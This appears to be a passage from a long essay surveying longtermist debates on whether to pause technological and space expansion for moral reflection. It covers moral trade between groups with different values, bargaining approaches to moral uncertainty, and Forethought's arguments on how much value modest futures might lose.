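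Japan is a partial precedent. Its rulers cut off most foreign contact for more than two centuries, until American warships forced them to open the country in the 1850s. A world government would face no foreign navy, but it would still find it hard to make a pause permanent. As Assadi points out, even one that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth remains habitable. To last indefinitely, it would need some way to prevent its own collapse, such as the exact copying of digital enforcers.

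### Whether moral inquiry would get worse

A long pause might also fail at its main task. Some critics argue that war and commerce, though harmful, punish false beliefs. A tribe that misunderstands its prey goes hungry, and a firm that misjudges its customers loses money. On this view, people who learn to reason carefully under such pressure also reason carefully about moral questions. If nothing punishes error, ideas may spread because they are fun to believe, make the believer look good or shame anyone who disagrees.

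Lack of growth could make this worse. Most people in a growing economy can do better without taking anything from others, but without growth they have more reason to fight over what there is, and to use moral arguments to do it. A group might hire clever people to argue that it deserves a larger share, with the conclusion decided in advance. The pause would then produce little moral progress, despite plenty of moral argument.

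A long ban on settling space would eventually end economic growth, though neither design requires people to stop it at once. An economy that grew by 2% a year would be about 400 million times larger after 1,000 years and 10^86 times larger after 10,000 years, a factor greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Assadi adds that once wealth per person stops rising, population growth might push people back towards subsistence, where they would have little time to reflect.

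Still, competition rewards people for knowing what wins, which may be neither true nor good. Tobacco companies did well for decades while denying that smoking causes cancer, and slave-owners often grew rich. The critics' argument is therefore stronger for science than for ethics. Ord agrees that ideas spread for reasons other than truth, but he thinks a culture of rigorous debate makes truth count for more. If so, a civilisation could replace some of the discipline of competition with better standards of argument. Nobody knows whether such standards would last for thousands of years without outside pressure.

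Stocker doubts that philosophers do their best work in isolation. The Greek historian Thucydides wanted to write something of permanent value, and he did so by describing a war he had lived through. Stocker also doubts there is a single answer to find. Athens prized political participation and personal liberty, while Sparta prized discipline and compulsory service, and no society could fully have both.

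If he is right, a pause that ends only when people discover the best way to live will never end. MacAskill had allowed for this in 2018, in one of the interviews that MichaelA collected. He suggested that people might be unable to resolve some disagreements and might settle on a compromise, with part of civilisation devoted to art and flourishing and other parts to pure bliss. The pause could then end when people agree on how to divide the future, even if they still disagree about what is best.

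### Looser rules and the dangers of competition

Ord thinks critics such as Hanson are attacking a straw man. In his comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he says that neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed banning all new technology until the long reflection was over. In *The Precipice*, he guesses that existential security needs only enough binding international rules to stop one or two countries from endangering everybody. He worries that a politically uniform world state could make things worse by leading to global tyranny or locking in bad values.

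This largely answers the first step of the critics' argument, because ordinary life could keep changing without anyone's permission. But the pause would then preserve fewer options, since a thousand years of unplanned cultural change might leave people with no interest in some of the futures it was supposed to keep open. A ban on superintelligent AI would also have to hold everywhere for as long as the pause lasted. If computers kept getting cheaper, more people would be able to break the ban, and inspectors would have to watch more of them. Rules that began as the bare minimum could become intrusive even if their purpose stayed the same.

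Without a pause, a society risks what Assadi calls an "evolutionary future," in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the spread of farming as an example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed larger populations, so they tended to win fights over land. In the future, digital minds might compete for work and gradually lose any trait that didn't help them do it, possibly including consciousness. Settlers in space might lose out to others who used every resource to make more copies of themselves. A universe full of such copies would be at least as uniform as a world under a stagnant global government, and its uniformity would come from competition rather than caution.

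Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or weapons and terrain that strongly favour defence could each prevent such a future. If it would be inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

Assadi gives no estimates. Someone who thought each of these was 50% likely would have to put the chance of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more, assuming that humanity survives. Such a future need not be terrible, since competition produced much of what people value today, and Assadi leaves open how good or bad it would be. But people who reject a pause because it might go wrong should compare it with a possible evolutionary future, not with one in which everyone freely chooses what happens.

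He considers coordination between independent powers more promising than world government, and his examples show that people can restrain competition without a central ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting positions, moved along by one spot a day, and policed the system themselves. Fishers can easily see who is in the wrong place, but a secret AI project or a distant launch would be much harder to detect. Countries did restrict the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which is closer to the scale a pause would need.

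### Correction without a final answer

Dai has a different reason for an AI pause. He thinks humans are currently too flawed to build extremely powerful technologies. In his view, they are bad at things such as philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. They are also easy to manipulate, and much of what they do is compete for status. He thinks time to think wouldn't be enough to fix this, so he proposes a "long self-correction", which might fail. His main reason for hope is that humans have somehow made progress on these problems over a very long time. He wants to preserve the conditions for that progress and make sure no one can permanently derail it.

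Ord replied that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing, although he would also have people learn more about what is physically possible. But Ord would make humanity safe first and then reflect, while Dai thinks humanity can't be safe until it has mostly corrected itself, because overconfident people might end the process too soon or make a mistake they could never undo.

Dai's version is harder to end. A commenter asked how anyone would know when humans were safe, and suspected the answer was never. People who accept that they judge themselves badly have reason to doubt any finding that they are ready. If they need certainty before they act, they will wait longer the more seriously they take Dai's warning.

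A reader of Forethought's newsletter went further and suggested a viatopia "all the way down", meaning a society that would never settle on a final answer about how to live. The reader feared that people might otherwise mistake a narrow end-state for a grand one. Such a society need not stagnate. Engineers build bridges without a final theory of physics, and a society without a final answer could likewise keep changing, improving and trying new things as long as it could correct its mistakes.

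A society that waited would have trouble only with irreversible steps. If it refused all of them until it had a final answer, it would refuse them for ever, including a settlement of other stars that would have gone well. To avoid this, it would have to allow some irreversible steps on a provisional judgement, perhaps with only part of its resources.

### Expiry dates, experiments and exit

A pause stays temporary if people who want to end it have a practical way to do so. Expiry dates, like those MacAskill and Assadi want in treaties, help because supporters of the pause then have to win a vote to extend it. Requiring every group to agree to a renewal would make the pause too fragile, because any one group could end it. A better rule might require a simple majority at first and more support at each later renewal, so that an old pause would need a stronger case than a new one. Bans on different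 technologies should also expire separately, or people might have to permit a dangerous technology to permit a safe one.

Refundable deposits could give governments a further reason to let a pause end on time. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and collaborators in which countries that sign environmental treaties would place large sums in escrow and lose them if they broke the rules. Governments that join a pause could do the same and get their deposits back when it expired. They would then have a financial reason to comply with the pause and not to renew it without good cause.

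Protected experiments would counter the second step, in which people forget that any other life is possible. Some communities could have a legal right to try new technologies, family structures or forms of government, even if most people disapproved. The results would give moral debates the real-world evidence that critics fear they would lose, and the participants' lives would show that change can go well. This right couldn't cover experiments that might spread by themselves, such as an engineered virus or a self-copying AI system. Officials would need to show that an experiment was dangerous in this way before they stopped it, because a cautious majority could refuse experiments for ever if the experimenters had to prove they were safe.

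Exit rights would let people leave a society that had become stagnant or oppressive, and their choices would give some evidence of which societies are better to live in. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill recommends fairly free migration for this reason. But he also suggests that international rules might have to stop any one country from growing populous enough to dominate the rest. If the most attractive countries reached their limits, people elsewhere would have nowhere better to go. Exit rights would then have to guarantee that people could found new societies as well as join existing ones.

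Even that would not free them from rules that applied to the whole world. They could escape such rules only by settling too far away for anyone to enforce them, and Ord's pause would have to forbid such settlement for as long as it lasted.

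## Whether agreement between moral views pulls towards the middle

Rules for the whole world need wide support, so cautious strategies often involve looking for plans that people with very different moral views can accept. MacAskill's viatopia, for example, relies on goods such as abundance and knowledge, which help with almost any goal. People give up little by seeking this kind of agreement while they are still preparing. They could give up much more once they have to decide how to use what they have, because a search for a plan that everyone can accept may end with a modest one.

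One reason agreement pulls towards the middle is that vetoes remove whatever any view finds abhorrent. Barrett and Schmidt write in *Moral uncertainty and public justification* that some liberal philosophers think a state may act only in ways it can justify to all reasonable people, which gives every reasonable view something like a veto. Suppose that ten views each reject 5% of modest plans and 40% of ambitious ones, because ambitious plans change more of what people care about. If the views judge independently, about 60% of the modest plans survive all ten vetoes, but only 0.6% of the ambitious ones. Real views overlap, so the effect would be weaker, but it would still favour modest plans as long as ambitious ones attract more objections.

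People may also blend the views that remain into a single plan. For example, one group might want to cover newly settled planets with great cities, and another with wild forests. If every planet has to follow the same plan, the two groups might agree on suburbs everywhere.

### One plan or several

Suppose each group values its own project at 10, the other group's project at 1 and the suburbs at 2. If every planet becomes suburbs, each group gets 2. If the groups divide the planets equally instead, each gets half of 10 plus half of 1, which is 5.5. Even tossing a coin for all the planets has an expected value of 5.5 for each group, although the loser would get 1.

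Dividing the planets between moral views and building suburbs on all of them are both compromises. The suburbs are worth so little because every planet has to follow the same plan, so the loss comes from uniformity rather than compromise itself.

Division is better than the blend even for fairly small groups. A group with a fraction f of the planets gets 1 + 9f from division, which is more than the blend's 2 whenever f is above one ninth. But the advantage shrinks as the number of groups grows. With nine equal groups, each gets 2 from division, though a blend of nine projects would probably be worth less to each than a blend of two.

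Some blends are also much better than suburbs. Forethought gives the example of one group that values only bliss and another that values mainly wisdom. They might agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise, which each group could value almost as much as getting everything it wanted. If a blend like this were worth 9 to both groups, they would do better to choose it than to divide the planets.

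### Moral trade

An equal division still leaves each group with little more than half of what it wanted. Groups can do better if they care about different things. If only one planet in a hundred could support a forest, the forest group could take all of those and leave the rest for cities. The forest group would then have as much forest as possible, and the city group would get about 99% of what it wanted.

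*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines a moral trade as an exchange made possible by differences between people's moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. Paul agrees to give up meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice, and both think the trade makes the world better.

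Even opponents can trade. Rebecca and Christopher each plan to give $1,000 to a campaign on gun control, on opposite sides. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so they both prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam. If two people have to choose a single project, they can draw lots, or the one who gets her way can move some of her donations to the other's favourite charity. An all-or-nothing choice therefore doesn't have to end in a blend that neither side likes.

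The second half of Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* applies this idea to the whole future. It considers a case in which most people never agree on what is best, but a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, finds the correct view and wants to act on it. That minority might still get most of what it wants. Similarly, a rich collector with only a tiny part of the world's wealth can buy most of the surviving Roman coins that show Julius Caesar, because the other owners care less about them than he does.

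In Forethought's main example, most people want a common-sense utopia, a world of abundance, freedom and happy lives, and a smaller group wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy. Since about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, the minority gives up almost nothing, and both groups get close to the best possible future by their own standards. Groups could also trade because they differ in patience or in attitudes to risk. A minority that cares about digital minds could offer the majority something in return for treating them well, provided that good treatment requires little sacrifice from the majority.

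Any such deal requires trust, because Victoria has to know that Paul has given up meat and that he wouldn't have done so anyway. Ord thinks the first problem is manageable, since people can inspect receipts or put down deposits that they lose if they cheat. Contract law can't solve the second, because nobody can observe what Paul would have done without the deal. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts unbreakable and find deals that people would have missed, which would help more with the first problem than the second.

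Moral trade is rare today outside politics. Legislators regularly exchange votes, and websites helped voters in different states do the same in the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. A site meant to redirect opposing political donations to charity in 2012 closed before arranging any trades.

### What could block trade

Under some moral views, two galaxies are exactly twice as good as one, and they should be used in a precise way. Someone with such a view who gets half of the galaxies loses half of the possible value. Two people with different views of this kind have little to offer each other unless they can find a good blend of the uses they favor. People with similar views may even gain less from trade than people with very different ones. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both value worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment.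 Annie and Bob can each probably strike a better bargain with Claudia than with each other.

If the correct view is of this kind, the future depends heavily on how much the view's supporters own before trading starts. Forethought roughly guesses that if 1% of people have altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about 10% of the people whose wants keep growing in proportion to their resources. Even if all those altruists agreed, a proportional division would give them only about 10% of the value they hoped for.

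Waiting could make this worse, because wants that no share of resources can satisfy may come to dominate as people get richer. People who are still fairly poor might give up their claims to distant galaxies in return for health, comfort and security. A long pause that made everybody rich could therefore make a good bargain harder to reach.

Threats are another danger. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her what she wants. Suppose that people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, and that these resources do 100 times as much harm as they could have done good. The harm then slightly outweighs the good done with the other 99%. People with the correct moral view may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

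How much damage threats do depends on how a moral view values good and bad things. On some views, the value of good things has a ceiling. If people add up the good and the bad before applying the ceiling, extra good things can make up for some bad ones. If they count the two separately, extra good things can't make up for bad ones once the value of the good has reached the ceiling. The table gives Forethought's judgements about whether trade would lead to a mostly great future.

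| Correct view of value | If people carry out some threats | If nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, with good and bad added together | Likely, unless bad things weigh heavily | Likely |
| Ceiling, with good and bad counted separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| No ceiling | Uncertain at best, and unlikely if bad things weigh heavily | Doubtful, unless other views can share the same resources |

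Forethought has not studied threats in depth, and little public research exists, partly because writing about them may make them more common. The judgements in the middle column are therefore less secure than the others.

Concentrated power would also prevent many trades, because people with the correct view might have nothing to bargain with. If one person in a thousand holds that view, a ruling group of ten people chosen at random has about a 1% chance of including any of them, while a group of 10,000 almost certainly includes some. Even if power is widely shared, the majority could still prevent trades by banning things that it cares little about and a minority values highly. The city group might outlaw forests because they look untidy, and lose almost nothing by its own standards.

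### Gains for every party

In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that threats and power grabs are less tempting when everyone can expect to become much richer. He proposed that governments and other groups start in advance to work out policies that would leave nearly everyone much better off, so that these are ready when advanced AI makes them possible.

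His argument starts with two parties that each hold half of the world's resources. If resources grow by 50% and one party takes 90% of the total, the other ends up with less than a third of what it had before. If they grow a thousandfold and one party takes 90%, the other still has 200 times as much as it started with.

Drexler assumes that each doubling of a party's resources is worth the same to it. Suppose that a party that tries to take 90% and fails keeps only what it started with. When resources grow by 50%, trying for 90% is better than accepting half if the chance of success is above about 41%. When they grow a thousandfold, the chance has to be above 92%, because half of the new total is already such an improvement that trying for more is hardly worth the risk.

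Even after the thousandfold growth, a 56% chance of success would be enough to make the risk worthwhile for a party that values every unit of resources equally. Such parties are also the hardest to satisfy through moral trade, so abundance does the least to restrain them.

Drexler describes his proposal as many different policies that are compatible with one another, and he doesn't want everyone to live in the same way. He looks for policies that the US military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor could all accept. These groups could keep their relative positions. In his illustration, the billionaires build starships, while the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft.

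But an agreement that benefits every party can still fall far short of the best one available. If the city group and the forest group both started at 1, suburbs worth 2 to each would double what they had. If they accepted the first plan that benefited both, they would never find out that they could have had 5.5. Animals and digital minds might also gain nothing if they had no part in the negotiations.

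### One planner who is unsure what is right

A single person or government may be torn between moral views in the same way. Suppose a planner thinks the city view and the forest view are equally likely to be correct. The standard approach is to maximise expected value across moral theories, which means weighting an option's value under each theory by that theory's probability and adding the results. Cities everywhere and forests everywhere each score 5.5, and suburbs score 2. The planner would choose a blend only if it scored more than 5.5. If she were 60% confident in the city view, cities everywhere would score 6.4, and a blend would have to score more than that.

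Newberry and Ord (2021) point out in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that this approach therefore tends to choose extreme options. A theory with very high stakes can also dominate the decision. If the planner thought there was a 1% chance that cities were worth 10,000, that possibility alone would add 100 to their score and she would build them everywhere. She would also have to compare amounts of value across theories, which is an unsolved problem.

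Bostrom (2009) suggested a different model, which he called "a kind of metaphor". The planner imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote. A theory with a 1% probability gets 1% of the seats, however high the stakes would be if it were true.

Newberry and Ord prefer a version in which the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions to a small minority. But the option with the most votes actually wins, so the planner never has to carry out an extreme plan that only a few delegates supported.

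With 50 delegates on each side, a failure to agree would give each side an expected value of 5.5, so neither would vote for the suburbs. Risk-averse delegates might accept a blend worth 4, because with Buchak's risk function r(p) = p², for example, they would value failing to agree at only 3.25. A planner who maximised expected value would reject that blend, so some moral parliaments settle for less than she would.

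#### When bargaining picks the middle

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the votes with a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. For two theories with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the planner chooses the option that maximises:

(v₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (v₂ − d₂)^p₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are the option's values under the two theories, and d₁ and d₂ are the values of a fallback that would apply if there were no agreement. Nobody knows what the fallback should be, since the negotiation is imaginary. One possibility is to set d₁ and d₂ to the lowest value each theory assigns to any of the serious options.

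In the planets example, that makes the fallback 1 for each theory. If the planner has to choose between cities, forests and suburbs, the formula gives 0 for cities, 0 for forests and 1 for suburbs, so she chooses the suburbs. If she can also divide the planets equally, the division scores 4.5, so she chooses that instead. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that the planner can always choose a lottery between options. A coin toss between cities and forests would also score 4.5, so their version of the rule would never recommend the suburbs.

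The bargaining rule does choose good compromises. In one of their examples, two extreme options are each worth 1 under a different theory and 0 under the other, while a third option is worth 0.7 under both. The bargaining rule chooses the third option whenever each theory has a probability between 30% and 70%. Maximising expected value gives the same answer if the planner treats the two theories' numbers as comparable. If she is 80% confident in one theory, however, maximising expected value chooses the best option under that theory, while bargaining still gives the compromise a two-thirds chance.

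The bargaining rule also has awkward results. If a donor is torn between poverty and animal welfare, splitting his money can be the right choice under the rule, but tossing a weighted coin to decide which cause gets all of it counts as equally good. Few people who want to split their donations would accept the coin toss.

The rule's advice also depends on how the planner groups her decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe two choices, each with high stakes under one theory and low stakes under the other. If the planner takes them separately, the rule tells her to toss a coin for each, and the outcome scores an average of 0 under both theories. If she takes them together, each choice is settled in favour of the theory with more at stake, and the outcome scores 9 under both. A government that settled every moral dispute separately could lose a lot of value this way, even if no single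 decision looked wrong.

In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred maximising expected value, but in the published version (2024) they leave open which approach is better.

A planner can also divide her resources between moral theories. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, examines an approach that allocates resources to each theory in proportion to its probability and then allows bargaining between them. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, discusses a similar proposal, on which a donor who is 60% confident in a theory that favours global health would give 60% of her donations to global health. A planner who never settles on one theory can therefore still support two ambitious projects.

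### Many communities

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a political version of division. He thought people differ too much for one kind of community to be best for everyone. His utopia is therefore a framework in which people can found, join and leave many different communities, and no community may force its way of life on outsiders. A community can be very strict with its own members, even abolishing private property, because they have chosen to live there. People would abandon communities that worked badly and copy those that worked well.

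Nozick distinguished three kinds of utopians: those who want to force everyone into one pattern, those who hope to persuade everyone to adopt it, and those who only want it to exist somewhere. His framework accommodates all but the first. It would produce a great variety of lives, and each community could be as ambitious as its members wanted.

However, some of those communities could be terrible. The right to leave doesn't protect those who can't use it, such as young children or digital minds designed to enjoy their servitude. Suppose that one community in a hundred is so cruel that it cancels out the value of 50 good ones. The framework as a whole then has only about half the value it would have if every community were good. Banning the cruel community would sacrifice very little value by comparison, so a narrow veto on such communities is worth having even though a general veto is not.

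It is hard to keep a veto narrow. Inspectors would need access to every community, including distant ones, and a majority could gradually extend the ban to whatever it disliked. People would also disagree about what counts as cruelty. For example, those who think digital minds can't suffer would see a ban on mistreating them as pointless interference.

Division also fails when people object to what others do, wherever they do it. Someone who thinks that eating meat is as bad as murder will not be satisfied if it happens only on other planets. Suppose the city group and the forest group each value the other's project at −6 instead of 1. Dividing the planets then gives each group half of 10 minus half of 6, which is 2, the same as they would get from suburbs everywhere. If they dislike each other's projects more than that, both do better with the suburbs.

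The objectors could pay the others to stop, but Ord points out that this might encourage bad behaviour. Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat could start eating it in the hope of being paid to stop. Ord expects people to stop making such offers if the offers are clearly making things worse. The two groups would then still have their original dispute, and the suburbs would be the best plan that both could accept.

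## How much an ambitious future would add

How much humanity would lose by stopping at any safe and modest future depends on how much better the best futures would be. For example, filling every planet with suburbs would be a serious loss only if cities or forests would be much better. Moral views differ by a factor of billions on how much better the best futures would be than a modest one.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that even a wonderful future might miss most of the value humanity could have achieved. Its example is a future it calls common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many cultures. Science advances without endangering anyone, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly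 suffer. A cautious strategy that led to this world would look like a great success, even if the world fell far short of what was possible.

### Measuring value with gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define a scale on which one future can have half the value of another. Extinction has a value of 0, and the best feasible future, which is about as good as the luckiest one in 10,000 of the ways things could go, has a value of 1. Any other future has value p if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. A mostly-great future is worth more than 0.5, and a near-best future, or eutopia, more than 0.9.

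The claim that common-sense utopia is worth less than half as much as the best future is a strong one. It implies that we should hope for a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction rather than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitive. They add that even if a gamble is better, it may not be right to take it, since someone may think it very wrong to run large risks on other people's behalf.

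The method also works only for moral views that obey orthodox decision theory. Someone who dislikes risk itself would turn down many gambles on ambitious futures while agreeing that those futures are far better. Anyone who inferred that person's values from these refusals would wrongly conclude that they consider a modest future nearly as good as the best.

### Flaws that nobody would notice

Common-sense utopia could fall short in ways its inhabitants would never complain about, most simply by being too small. If value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Its inhabitants wouldn't feel the loss, because a larger civilisation wouldn't make them any better off.

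Population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, raises another problem. Suppose the same resources can support 100 lives with a wellbeing of 50 each or 1,000 lives with a wellbeing of 10 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the larger population is better by 10,000 to 5,000. A critical-level view counts only wellbeing above a threshold and subtracts any shortfall below it. On that view, with a threshold of 8, the smaller population is better by 4,200 to 2,000. Whichever view people follow, they lose about half of the possible value if the other is correct. With a threshold of 12, the larger population would have a value of −2,000, which is worse than having no people.

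Disagreements about wellbeing hardly matter when people are deciding whether to build a hospital, but they would matter enormously to people who could design new minds. Those people might fill worlds with beings who feel constant bliss but know and choose nothing. Someone who values knowledge and friendship for their own sake would see this as almost total waste, while someone who values only experience would be just as dismayed by a universe of accomplished people who were moderately happy.

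Digital minds may greatly outnumber biological ones, so a mistake about them could matter more than everything else. If they are owned like software, they may live much worse lives than they could have, even if they never suffer. If they can vote, they may soon outvote humans, which would be a disaster on views that give human values special importance. Any rule for dividing space could also go wrong. If settlers keep whatever they reach first, a few people might end up with nearly everything. Equal shares would give many galaxies to people who have no use for them. Some environmentalists might want to keep most of the universe as a nature reserve, which other people would consider a waste.

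Impatience is a further danger. Suppose that people in 2100 value each year 2% less than the year before. They would accept a policy that made 2101 better by one unit and every year from 2300 onwards worse by half a unit, because to them the later losses add up to only about 0.44 of a unit. Over a million years, those losses would actually total about 500,000 units.

Caution does not reliably protect against such mistakes, because there is often no safe default. A civilisation that leaves the galaxies empty for fear of misusing them makes an enormous mistake if empty galaxies are a waste. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention two errors that a timid society would be especially likely to make. It might ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural or disruptive, much as most countries ban most recreational drugs. It might also become so afraid of moral error that it stifled the freedom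 and openness people need to improve their values.

Their historical evidence is that most people since the invention of farming have lived with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishment, and that often even the victims did not see these as wrong. On many moral views, today's world is also deeply flawed, though for different reasons. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and people who care about animals point to the tens of billions that live in misery on farms. This is good evidence that societies overlook large flaws, but weaker evidence about common-sense utopia, which by definition is free of several of them.

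### When value is a product

A single flaw does the most damage if value is the product of several factors rather than their sum. Suppose five things matter, perhaps happiness, freedom, diversity, scale and the treatment of digital minds, and each is scored from 0 to 1. If a future scores 0.8 on all five, the product is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, six factors average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02 because one of them is 0.03.

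In their simple model, a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures are worth less than about 0.034. The best one in 10,000 is worth about 0.64, and a mostly-great future must be worth at least half that, or 0.32. Only about 0.6% of futures are.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent, but a civilisation that gets one right may tend to get the others right too. In the extreme case, where all five scores are always equal, the average future is worth about 0.17 and about 13% of futures are mostly great. A society that was good at finding and correcting its mistakes might somewhat resemble this case, which is a reason to value the reflection that cautious strategies recommend.

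Under this model, boldness alone doesn't make a future better. If a cautious civilisation scores 0.8 on all five factors, and a bold one scores 1 on four and 0.3 on the fifth, multiplying the scores gives the cautious civilisation a slightly higher total, 0.33 to 0.30. Caution greatly reduces a future's value only if it keeps some factor close to zero, as it might if scale matters and nobody ever leaves Earth.

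The case for multiplying rests mostly on analogy. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone whose life is going well except for chronic pain or severe depression may be closer to an average level of wellbeing than to the best. This shows that some flaws can spoil nearly everything else. But someone who lacks only an ear for music loses very little, and getting cultural diversity wrong, for example, might be more like lacking an ear for music than like having chronic pain.

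### Survival and flourishing

In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell again multiply the chance of surviving this century (S, for surviving) by the average value of surviving futures (F, for flourishing). They measure F as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) illustrates the model with an S of 80% and an F of 10%, which MacAskill says are close to his own views. Making survival certain would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as the best would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as making survival certain.

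In general, the ratio between the two possible gains is S(1 − F) / F(1 − S). The first row of the table shows this ratio for someone who thinks that surviving futures will be very good on average, and the next three rows show it for three of MacAskill's pairs of numbers.

| Survival (S) | Flourishing (F) | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 16% | 16% | 1 |
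| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

MacAskill adds that a world that narrowly escapes catastrophe is probably badly coordinated or vulnerable, so its future is likely to be worse than average. Saving it is then worth less than the model implies. He and Trammell also think that if only humans died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually, which would recover some of the lost value.

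But the ratios measure only the room for improvement, and people may be unable to achieve much of that improvement. Suppose the same effort could either remove 1% of the risk to survival or close 0.01% of the gap in flourishing. On MacAskill's figures, it would add 0.02% of the best feasible value if spent on survival, but only 0.0072% if spent on flourishing. MacAskill considers this difficulty the strongest argument against his position, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly comparable priority.

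The ratio also depends on F, and people can disagree about F even if they agree completely about what the future will look like. Someone who expects a common-sense utopia might put F at 80% or at almost nothing, depending on whether they think value keeps growing with resources.

### If value has no ceiling

On a linear view, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Total utilitarianism is the standard example. If common-sense utopia uses the resources of one star out of the roughly 10²² within reach, it has almost none of the value of the best feasible future.

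Settling all those stars would not be enough either. On a linear view, each portion of resources adds value independently of the rest, so some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit, and the best future would repeat it almost everywhere. That arrangement might be a long-lived society the size of a planet, or a brief moment of bliss on a computer no bigger than a sugar cube. A civilisation that filled every galaxy with lives that produced only 1% as much value as the best use of the same resources would achieve vastly more than common-sense utopia, but it would still lose 99% of the possible value.

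The seriousness of this problem depends on how much better the best things are than ordinary good ones. In wealth, city size and scientific citations, a few cases are far larger than the rest, and the value of experiences may follow a similar pattern. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy could be worth ten years of life. Taken literally, his claim makes five such seconds worth more than a period about 60 million times as long. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men were exaggerating.

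They also cite a 2023 survey in which Gómez-Emilsson and Percy asked people to compare their most intense experience with their second most intense. More than half said the first was at least twice as intense. If a person has had 1,000 memorable experiences and their intensity follows an exponential distribution, in which extreme values are rare, a gap that large should occur in about one in 500 cases. Only a distribution with very extreme peaks would produce it half the time.

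The answers therefore fit the idea that a few experiences are far more intense than the rest, but they are weak evidence about value. People have no unit for intensity, so many may say "twice" when they mean "clearly more". An intense experience can also be terrifying. And nobody has measured value per unit of resources, which is what matters on a linear view. If a mind that could feel 1,000 times as much joy needed 1,000 times as much computing power, building it would be no better than building 1,000 ordinary minds.

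Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that extreme values are important even if we are only uncertain how much better the best use of resources is than a typical use. If there is a 90% chance that the best use is twice as good and a 10% chance that it is 1,000 times as good, it is about 100 times as good on average. This reasoning works if the uncertainty is about facts, such as what larger minds could feel, because the value of the typical use is fixed and can serve as the unit. If the uncertainty is moral, someone could just as well hold the value of the best use fixed. The typical use would then be worth 45% of the best on average, and a modest future would look fairly good.

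### The case for a ceiling

Linear views imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people find this absurd. If common-sense utopia makes the best possible use of one star, the gamble is about 10¹⁷ times as good on linear views.

In Forethought's paper on maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi report the opposite intuition, that no future could be good enough to justify a 99.9% risk of painless extinction if the alternative were a guaranteed common-sense utopia. They offer this as their own common-sense judgement rather than a finding about what most people think, though many people would probably share it.

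A ceiling on value would explain the judgement. Bounded total utilitarianism holds that the value of an outcome always rises with everybody's total wellbeing but never passes a limit. This also deals with an old puzzle, the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize starts at 2 and doubles with every tail. Each possible length of the game adds 1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite, and a person with a linear view should give up any finite amount to play. If value has a ceiling, there is a limit to what anyone should give up.

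However, refusing the gamble with a 99.9% risk of extinction, whatever the prize, commits someone only to thinking that common-sense utopia has at least 0.1% of the value of the best future. To consider it mostly great, they would also have to prefer it to an even chance of the best future or extinction, and to consider it near-best, they would have to prefer it to a 90% chance of the best future. Risk aversion could also explain many refusals even if value has no ceiling. With Buchak's risk function r(p) = p², a 0.1% chance gets a weight of one in a million, so Bob would refuse the gamble even if the prize were 900,000 times as good as common-sense utopia.

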